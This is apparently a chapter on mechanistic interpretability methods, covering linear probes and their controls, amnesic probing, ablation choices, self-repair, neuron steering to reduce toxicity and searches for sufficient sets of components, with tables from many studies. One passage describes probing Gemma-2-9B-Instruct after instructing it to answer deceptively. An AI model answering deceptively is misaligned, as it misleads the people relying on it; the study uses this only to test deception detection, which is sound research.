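The logit lens and its corrections describe a vector with words or word fragments, so they can miss a property that has no token. A linear probe can test for such a property directly. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. The model's vocabulary has 729 tokens for moves, such as putting a 5 in row 3, column 4, but no token for the fact that row 3 already contains a 5. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 probes, one for each digit in each row, column and box, and in the middle layers the probes were always right.

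A yes-or-no probe computes

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $x$ is a vector from the model, $w$ is a direction of the same length and $b$ is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged.

Researchers have to choose the labels a probe is trained to predict, and a poor choice can hide what the model represents. Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained probes to predict the digit in each cell, which is how most people would describe a Sudoku board. Those probes never exceeded about 80% accuracy. The model tracks rows, columns and boxes, but these results alone might have suggested that it keeps only a rough record of the puzzle. The logit lens avoids this choice because it needs no labels.

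### Building a probe for one component

1. Record the component's own output at a fixed position, such as the last token before the prediction. The whole residual stream also contains what every other component wrote, so a probe trained on it can succeed even if this component contributed nothing.
2. Collect equal numbers of examples with and without the property, or give the two classes equal weight. Match the classes on anything else that could give the answer away, such as the current token or the length of the prompt.
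3. Split the data by context. Examples from the same passage or template belong in the same split, because otherwise the probe can do well by recognising the passage. Holding out whole categories is stricter. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, a study of why language models count badly, trained probes on five kinds of object and tested them on three others.
4. Fit a regularised logistic regression, which minimises

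$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-y_i \log p_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b)$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) leaves $b$ unpenalised, tries four values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1, and keeps the one with the lowest validation error.
5. Test the probe once on the held-out examples, then train the same probe on scrambled labels for comparison.

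Reporting the AUC as well as the accuracy is useful because the AUC does not depend on the probe's threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes at the start of a puzzle and applied them later in the solution. Accuracy fell toward zero as the grid filled up, because the old threshold no longer fit the data, but the AUC stayed at 1.0 for the middle layers.

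A single neuron is a special case. Its output is always a multiple of its write vector $c_u$, so the probe computes

$$w \cdot (a_u c_u) + b = a_u\,(w \cdot c_u) + b$$

and the activation $a_u$ is the only thing that varies. The probe amounts to a threshold on one number. It tests what the neuron detects and gives no information about what it writes. The penalty also removes any part of $w$ that is perpendicular to $c_u$, since that part has no effect on the predictions. The fitted direction is therefore parallel to the write vector whatever the neuron does, and a cosine of 1 or −1 between them means nothing. An attention head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so probing its output is more informative.

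### 769 parameters or 38.6 million

A yes-or-no probe on a vector of 768 numbers has 768 weights and one constant, or 769 parameters. A probe that scores all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 × 768 weights, about 38.6 million.

Even the small probe can fit noise. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate 769 points under any labels, including random ones, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. The output of a single GPT-2 small head varies in only 64 dimensions, so there the number is 65. Success on the training data is therefore no evidence that the output encodes the label, and the penalty and the held-out test are essential.

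The large probe also has few training examples for most tokens, because most tokens are rare. It has the same shape as the unembedding, so it can become a new next-token predictor that uses anything that happens to accompany a token, as can the separate maps for GPT-2's attention heads in the previous section. *Counting Circuits* (2026) instead extends the tuned lens, also a trained readout, to heads. It trains one map per layer and passes each head's output through that head's own slice of the output matrix. It compares this with training an unconstrained map for each of 784 heads, which takes about 362 million parameters in total.

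If the question is whether a component promotes years, or feminine pronouns, a yes-or-no probe is usually enough.

### Asking about promotion

One approach is to train a probe on the component's output to predict whether the next token belongs to a chosen class. If the question is about the model rather than the text, the label should come from the token the model predicts, which may differ from the one that follows in the text.

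High accuracy shows that the component's output differs before tokens of the class the probe predicts, but not whether the component raises or lowers those tokens' logits. For example, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons that make years less likely, and a probe on one of them could still predict years well.

The other approach compares directions. Train a probe for the property on the residual stream, and call its direction $w$. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so the probe's score splits in the same way as a logit, and neuron $u$ contributes $a_u\,(w \cdot c_u)$. To see whether the neuron directly promotes a class of tokens $C$, compute its average static score for the class:

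$$s_{u,C} = c_u \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (U_C - \bar U)\big)$$

where $U_C$ is the average unembedding row of the tokens in $C$ and $\bar U$ is the average over the whole vocabulary. A neuron with a large $w \cdot c_u$ and an $s_{u,C}$ near zero adds to the property that the probe measures without directly promoting the class.

The cosine between the probe's weight vector $w$ and the class's unembedding direction measures how closely the two align, but it needs to be compared with the cosine between random directions. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions and about 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions.

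Garcia used such cosines to study counting in Qwen3-8B, with prompts that asked, for example, how many cats a passage mentions. Probes on the average state at the mentions recovered the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, while the logit lens on the same averages ranked the right number first among the number tokens at most 23.4% of the time. $R^2$ and accuracy are different measures, but the gap was similar when both methods were scored on accuracy for counts from 1 to 9. Rounding the probe's estimate gave the right digit for 98.7% of prompts, and the model's own logits, restricted to the nine digits, gave it for 13.7%. The average absolute cosine between the probe directions and the unembedding rows for numbers was 0.016, against 0.013 for random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space. To check that higher values were possible, Garcia trained a probe for the token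 the model was about to predict. Its cosine was 0.115, against 0.035 for the count probe in the same comparison.

Garcia concludes that the model encodes the count where the unembedding cannot read it. The behavioural gap supports this, but the cosines are weaker evidence because a single direction running from low counts to high ones could not match the unembedding row for every digit anyway. The cosine also depends on the method used to find the direction. Garcia tried four methods in the last few layers. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, gave 0.011, while subtracting one group's average state from another's gave 0.038, about three times the random value. Garcia treats both as close to random.

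We should expect these methods to differ, because a probe's direction is the one that best detects a property, which may not be the direction the component writes. Suppose a head in the four-token model adds (1, 0) whenever a passage is about animals, and also adds a varying amount of (1, 1) for unrelated reasons. The best probe's direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the unrelated part.

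| Token | Unembedding row | Score of what the head writes, (1, 0) | Score of the probe's direction, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| cat | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| run | (0, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The probe is perfectly accurate, but reading its direction through the unembedding would wrongly suggest that the head lowers "run" most. If the unrelated part has the same average in both groups, the difference between the groups' average outputs is (1, 0), which gives the correct scores. Multiplying the probe's direction by the covariance matrix of the outputs also recovers (1, 0), up to its length. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the covariance in a similar way to compare probes. Cosines weighted by the covariance accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of data worked on another, compared with 56%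 for ordinary cosines.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared a probe's direction with those of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a fixed direction much like a write vector. The probe distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by the dot product of their direction with the probe's, ignoring the sign, and again by how much a small change in the feature's activation changed the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". The top 100 of the two rankings shared 12 features. That is about twenty times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

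Tests that removed features supported this. Removing sixteen features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for sixteen that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Choosing features by their activation as well as their alignment with the probe raised the rate from 6.1% to 17.6%. The same applies to neurons, since $w \cdot c_u$ is a static score and a poor guide to neurons that are seldom active.

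### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

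| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not reliably improve selectivity.

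Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first-layer probes may be more accurate only because they can identify the word more easily there.

Critics object that the control task does not isolate the probe's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task is unlike any real language task because its ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, although its other tests suggested that this method itself learned the least. Control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can tell words apart in the representation. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on one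 representation, but a low value does not show that the representation lacks the property.

A control should test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels outperformed this control in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUC of 0.263 on the Qwen model tested and 0.284 on the Llama model.

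A probe for the class of the next token can use the current token as a shortcut, since years often follow "in". The equivalent control is a second probe trained on labels shuffled among examples with the same current token. If the real probe does no better than this one, its accuracy shows only that the component's output depends on the current token.

A linear probe can also miss information that is there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its internal states during reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, while a probe with its own attention mechanism reached 87.98%. With random labels, the attention probe fell to 28.24%, about chance, so it was probably not solving the questions itself.

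### When the property is present but unused

Controls of this kind can show that a component's output contains a property, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by removing the property and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. The model was BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides.

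"Amnesic Probing" removed a property from BERT's representations by training a linear classifier to predict it, deleting the directions the classifier used, and repeating this until no such classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. One control deleted the same number of random directions. Another gave the correct labels back to the model to check whether losing the property explained the damage to its word predictions. Before any change, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in a setting where it could see the word it had to predict.

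| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
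| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes for phrase boundaries did far better than guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing each property. With only six data points, only a very strong relationship would be detectable, so the phrase-boundary result is more convincing evidence than the lack of correlation.

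The top row is hard to interpret because Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Almost anything would fail after that, as the random control shows. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original removal method, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties.

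They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the one running from that class's average to the average of the others. Removing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions and reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. Removing detailed parts of speech reduced accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions. BERT therefore uses this information, but depends on it much less than the original numbers suggest.

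Recent studies find the same gap in other models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model outputs the wrong value from a set of about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe on the final layer's state identified the right value in 73.9% of these cases, 37 times the chance rate. The unembedding uses the same state, apart from normalisation, but favours a wrong token. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds three readable properties in transformers trained on bracket sequences, but removing the directions for two of them, nesting depth and distance, has almost no effect on performance.

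Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a component is unimportant either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that in a vision transformer that counts objects, middle-layer states affect the answer even though probes decode the count from them poorly.

### Probing individual heads

A linear probe that classifies accurately from a head's output shows that the output contains information about the label, but not that later layers use it. *For What Reason?* (2026) probes every head on sentences whose meaning depends on "so" or "yet", and uses the best scores to locate where the model makes its decision. Two heads in layer 3 allow near-perfect classification, from which the paper infers that "early representations also contribute significantly to the decision process", but the probes do not show that the model uses these heads' outputs. Testing hundreds of heads also makes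 a few high scores likely by chance, so the best heads need a fresh test set.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that the obvious interpretation of a head can fail even when the head matters to the task and a probe can read it. Probes on groups of five heads in three models identified the kind of problem a prompt posed, such as arithmetic or dates, with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93, and removing the heads impaired the task. But in the cases tested, copying a head's output into another prompt did not cleanly transfer the operation, such as addition, that it seemed to represent.

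Separating the heads can still improve a probe. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the relation between two names, such as parent and child, just before the model produced the second. With five relations and five examples of each, probes on the separate head contributions reached 91.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 86.8% for the full attention state. Part of the gain may come from having many more numbers to choose from, since they selected the 3,000 most useful for each relation. They also calculated how much each head contributed to the probe's decision by multiplying each number by its weight and summing the products for each head. They stress that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's.

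Kniazev and Fijalkow used probes and the logit lens together on their Sudoku model. The probes showed that the residual stream records which digits each row, column and box contains. Direct logit attribution showed that heads attending to a particular box, for example, lower the logits of moves that would repeat a digit already in it and raise those of the missing digits. A head that carries the information "this box contains a 5" therefore suppresses the tokens for placing a 5 there. Someone who saw only the probe's label might wrongly expect the head to promote them.

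### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Logistic regression on raw activations is hard to beat for detecting a property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared it with probes trained on sparse autoencoder features. They expected these features to help when data are poor, because each should already correspond to a recognisable concept.

They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, with labels such as whether a headline was on the front page, and trained probes on the last token's state in Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data, so that test scores didn't affect the choice, and then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the test AUC. With plentiful data, adding them made the average test AUC slightly worse, although an autoencoder probe was the best on validation data for 14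 datasets. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, or the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, they compared the autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

The study tests only detection, and it uses whole states rather than the outputs of single components. It gives little reason to train an autoencoder just to find out whether a component's output contains a property.

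### Why a linear readout works at all

Linear probes are surprisingly successful for such a simple method, given that a transformer is highly non-linear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this success to the architecture. The unembedding is a linear map, and so is the product of a head's value and output matrices. A property that the model passes on through one of these maps must be in a form that a linear map can extract.

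Their theorem starts from a property $f$ that one can recover linearly from the output of such a map $W$. For some fixed vector $\phi$ and every context $c$,

$$\phi \cdot W h(c) = g(f(c))$$

where $h(c)$ is the model's state and $g$ turns the property's value into a number. Setting $w_f = W^{\top}\phi$ gives $w_f \cdot h(c) = g(f(c))$. Any two contexts with the same value of $f$ must therefore have the same component along $w_f$, and can differ only in perpendicular directions. The information about $f$ that the map passes on lies in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

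The theorem assumes that a linear readout of the property exists and concludes that a fixed linear subspace carries the property. The proof is short because this assumption is already close to the conclusion. The theorem does not identify which properties meet the assumption, so it cannot be used to predict whether a new probe will succeed.

Saurez and colleagues tested the broader claim that linear maps force models to use linear representations. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its unembedding with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the probe succeeded. A non-linear output therefore allows representations that a linear probe cannot read, though the evidence comes from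 one small model and one task.

Saurez and colleagues also argue that a token supplies the direction for its own concept, so a head's output for "France" should resemble its output for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, 86.0% to 97.6% of heads, depending on the dataset, gave outputs for a class name that were closer to their outputs for descriptions of that class than to those for descriptions of other classes. Using only the class names as directions, the best single head identified the right animal category out of six 84.2% of the time, though choosing the best of 1,024 heads somewhat inflates that figure. In GPT-2 small, the best head was right only 25.4% of the time, not far above the 16.7% expected by chance.

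The theory also gives a reason to distinguish readability from promotion. Every later attention head applies its own linear map to the residual stream, so a component may write a property in a form that one of those heads can read but the unembedding cannot.

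## Testing a reading by changing the component

If a neuron promotes words for drinks, removing it should make those words less likely, and amplifying it should make them more likely. Their probabilities should change more than those of unrelated words, and more than they would if a comparable neuron were altered. A convincing token list can fail this test because it is wrong or because the rest of the model responds to the change.

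### The procedure

1. Write down the prediction before changing anything. List the tokens the component should raise, taking the sign of its activation into account, and choose comparison tokens from the lists of other components in the same layer.
2. Choose positions where the component is active, since removing a neuron with an activation near zero changes almost nothing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed attention heads one at a time and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest.
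3. Run the model normally, then with the component's output replaced, then with its activation multiplied by a number such as 2.
4. Subtract the average logit in each run, and compare the change for the listed tokens with the change for the comparison tokens.
5. Repeat with other components from the same layer whose outputs have a similar length. A neuron picked at random is often nearly inactive, which makes it too easy a comparison.

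Oskin's amplification results show why the comparison tokens matter. Amplifying components of GPT-2 raised the logits of a component's own listed tokens by 1.94, those of tokens on other components' lists by 0.63 and those of random tokens by 0.14. About a third of the rise was therefore not specific to the component. In Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 1.05, 0.02 and −0.01.

Raw logits are a poor measure of the change because removing a component also rescales every logit. The predicted token's raw logit in GPT-2 is typically about −78, so a 1% change in scale moves it by almost 0.8. Oskin instead uses the margin, which is the predicted token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Rescaling changes the margin by the same percentage, but the margin is much closer to zero, so it moves far less. In GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin typically disagreed in 39% of cases about whether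 a removal had helped or hurt the prediction.

### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in the logits when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change in the logits when later components respond to the change. In the rotated four-token model, removing the neuron has its largest direct effect on the logit for "dog", but once the later layers respond, the logit for "run" falls most.

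Apart from the normalisation, the logit lens calculates a component's direct effect, so the direct effect will always appear to confirm the lens's reading. A test therefore has to recompute the later layers after the component is changed. The direct effect is mainly useful for explaining the result.

### What to put in the component's place

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output, since a transformer has no "off" value for a component. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on an unrelated input.

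Suppose a neuron activates at about 5 on most text and at 6 before words for drinks. Zero ablation removes all 6 units, including the usual 5, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation removes only the extra unit caused by this context, which is closer to what a reading such as "promotes drinks" describes. Resampling keeps the output realistic but adds information from the wrong passage. Its results vary a lot between replacements, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

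Zero ablation is the most likely to put the model in a state it never encounters in normal use. Rushing and Nanda found an example in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation comes after the attention heads. Zeroing one head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to that logit. Removing the head shortened the final vector, so the normalisation scaled up all the remaining contributions.

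The choice of replacement matters less when researchers remove a prediction's largest contributors together. Oskin tried all three replacements on the same components, and the share of predictions that changed varied by at most seven percentage points between them.

### Why a correct reading can fail

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

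The later layers were compensating. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the leading token's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

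Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of training data for each model. They measure compensation, or self-repair, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the prediction improved.

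Part of the self-repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalisation. For a head with nothing after it except that normalisation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scale of the final vector before and after the removal. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

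Oskin found compensation of a similar size when removing several components at once. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors from the 12-layer model lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

The next layer can also counteract amplification. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when they doubled it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction instead, especially early in the network.

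The correction is selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer almost completely cancelled some of the strongest directions and reinforced others by about half. A neuron that writes along a cancelled direction would have little total effect in either test. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering a model sometimes requires amplifying a feature to ten times its normal maximum, but they did not test this. They found no such correction in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so a clear result on GPT-2 may not hold for newer models.

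Other components can duplicate a component's function. If two neurons each promote "tea" strongly enough to put it first, removing either one leaves "tea" in first place. The logit for "tea" still falls, so measuring it reveals the effect. A backup that becomes active only when the first neuron is missing is harder to detect, because it restores the logit.

If removing a component doesn't change the output, a backup component may have compensated for the loss, or a later component may have been cancelling the removed component's write all along. You can tell these cases apart by looking at the later components in the normal run, where a cancelling component is already active but a backup contributes little. In both cases, the token list may correctly describe the removed component's direct effect.

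### Strengthening ten neurons to reduce toxicity

Geva and colleagues used token lists to make a 24-layer GPT-2 model produce less toxic text. They searched the 30 tokens that each write vector promotes most for harmless words such as "safe" and "peace", and in under five minutes chose ten neurons in the upper layers. One promotes "thank" and "apologies", and another promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". The researchers then fixed all ten activations at 3, a relatively high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. They scored the 20-token continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier.

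| Intervention | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons with non-toxic token lists | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an earlier method | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Blocking banned words | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked neurons cut the toxicity rate by 47%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose moderately.

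The third row is the closest thing to a control. Geva and colleagues drew those ten neurons at random from the ones whose token lists the classifier had rated clearly non-toxic. Strengthening them reduced toxicity by only 10%, so the choice of neurons matters, and the token lists were a useful guide to it. But this was a single draw, and strengthening the hand-picked neurons also disrupted the model more, raising its perplexity further. That disruption might account for some of their larger reduction in toxicity. A better control would use neurons that raise perplexity as much as the hand-picked ones do.

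The experiment also measured toxicity rather than the logits of the listed tokens, so it tests the individual lists only indirectly. Fixing a neuron's activation at 3 at every position is far from its normal behavior, so the result does not show that these neurons keep GPT-2's output from being toxic in ordinary use. Geva and colleagues warn against using the method in practice without further work.

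### Do descriptions predict what steering does?

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of thousands of neurons and sparse autoencoder features. A language model wrote each description from one of three sources: passages that strongly activate the neuron or feature, the top and bottom of its logit lens list, or the tokens whose logits changed most when it was amplified on random prompts.

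To test a description, researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. They adjusted the strengths so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a similar amount. A second language model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts best matched it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

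For features of Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time using descriptions from activating passages, 56.5% using the logit lens and 54.9% using amplification. The logit lens did as well as amplification even though the amplification descriptions came from the same kind of intervention as the test. All three methods beat guessing, but the judge was still wrong more than 40% of the time.

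Descriptions based on activating passages predicted which inputs activate a feature better than descriptions based on the logit lens. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rates were 85.6% and 71.2%, where chance was 50%. Combining the two sources generally gave the best descriptions. For example, one feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war. Together, the passages and the promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

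Choosing between three sets of texts is a fairly lenient test, because a vague description may be enough to pass. Lee and colleagues used a stricter one. They steered with each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", found the 25 tokens that rose most in rank, and counted how many were also in a lens's top 25.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
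| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Random lists would score about 0.05% on GPT-2, so the lenses clearly identify some of the tokens that features promote. But even the best list misses about 85% of the tokens that steering raises most, and the results were worse for features in earlier layers. This is partly due to the scoring, because a token that already ranks near the top cannot rise much and so can't be among the 25, even if the feature promotes it strongly.

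### Which components does a prediction need?

One can also start from a prediction and look for the components behind it. Oskin did this in the 12-layer model, which has 46,080 components, for next tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. Oskin found that 53 components carry 90% of the net total, but calculated this from an ordinary run and so added two experiments.

One experiment removes components in order of contribution until the top token changes. This took a median of 13 components. Removing a similar number of components at random changed at most 5% of predictions.

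The other keeps a small set of components and zeroes all the rest at the position of the prediction. The kept components then recompute their outputs from what remains. Oskin's search for such a set starts with the components whose removal changes the prediction. If the kept set doesn't reproduce the original token, the search adds the components that provide input to the weakened ones. Once the model predicts the original token again, the search drops every component that isn't needed for that prediction.

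The search found these sufficient sets for 115 predictions, and their median size was 8 components. Oskin had excluded the 12% of predictions that the model makes from the token embedding alone. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight largest contributors did so 7% of the time. A component's direct contribution is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in a sufficient set, probably because the largest contributors depend on other components for their input.

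Eight components are enough to produce the answer, yet 13 must be removed to change it, because several different sets can produce the same token and a removal has to disrupt all of them. When Oskin started the search from random components, the search usually found another sufficient set, and about a fifth of these sets shared no components with the original. Zeroing everything except the 8 also removes the components that promote rival tokens. The 13 are necessary only as a group, and removing any one of them may not change the answer.

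Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve models from other developers. The table gives medians, and the samples differ somewhat between columns.

| Model | Carry 90% | Removal changes the token | Sufficient | Sufficient sets found / predictions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's 12-layer model | 53 | 13 | 8 | 115 / 150 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 / 150 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 6 | 16 | 141 / 150 |
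| SmolLM2 360M | 60 | 8 | 3 | 97 / 150 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71 | 8 | 4 | 71 / 150 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 22 | 2 | 134 / 150 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76 | 14 | 2 | 100 / 150 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 / 150 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 136 | 26 | 2 | 121 / 150 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 12 | 3 | 65 / 150 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 14 | 4 | 102 / 150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 / 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 / 60 |

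The median sufficient set is small in every model, from 2 to 16 components, and has only 2 in the two largest models. However, the search failed on nearly half of the predictions in Qwen2.5 7B and on more than half in three smaller models. The medians cover only the predictions where the search succeeded, which may be the easier ones.

Zeroing almost everything at a position is an extreme intervention that could itself create the result. To check this, Oskin replaced the zeros with a linear estimate of what each layer would normally write. With a simpler search, the median set had 18 components using these estimates and 16 using zeros, so the small sets do not depend on zeroing. Their effect does depend on context, since they gave the original token only 7% of the time in a different one.

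These sets are sufficient only in a narrow sense, because all the earlier positions compute normally and an attention channel in the set can bring in information that thousands of other components helped to produce. The search shows that small sufficient sets exist, but it checks every step against the known answer, so it can't identify one before we know what the model predicts.

### Names taken from behaviour

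Oskin also names components from the predictions they contribute to instead of from their write vectors. For each of 1.5 million predictions, Oskin recorded the components that carry 90% of the net total. A component's name is the set of tokens it repeatedly helped to predict. About 57% of the components appeared at least 20 times, and most of these had tokens that belonged together more than random tokens of the same frequency. Overall, 48% of the model's components received names, mostly grammatical categories such as negated auxiliary verbs, first names or units of measurement.

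A component's name also includes the share of a token's total contribution that the component usually supplies. This share is fairly stable across contexts, and it predicts how much deleting the component hurts the model's performance.

| Component's share of the contribution | Logit lost when Oskin deleted it |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | About 0.3 |
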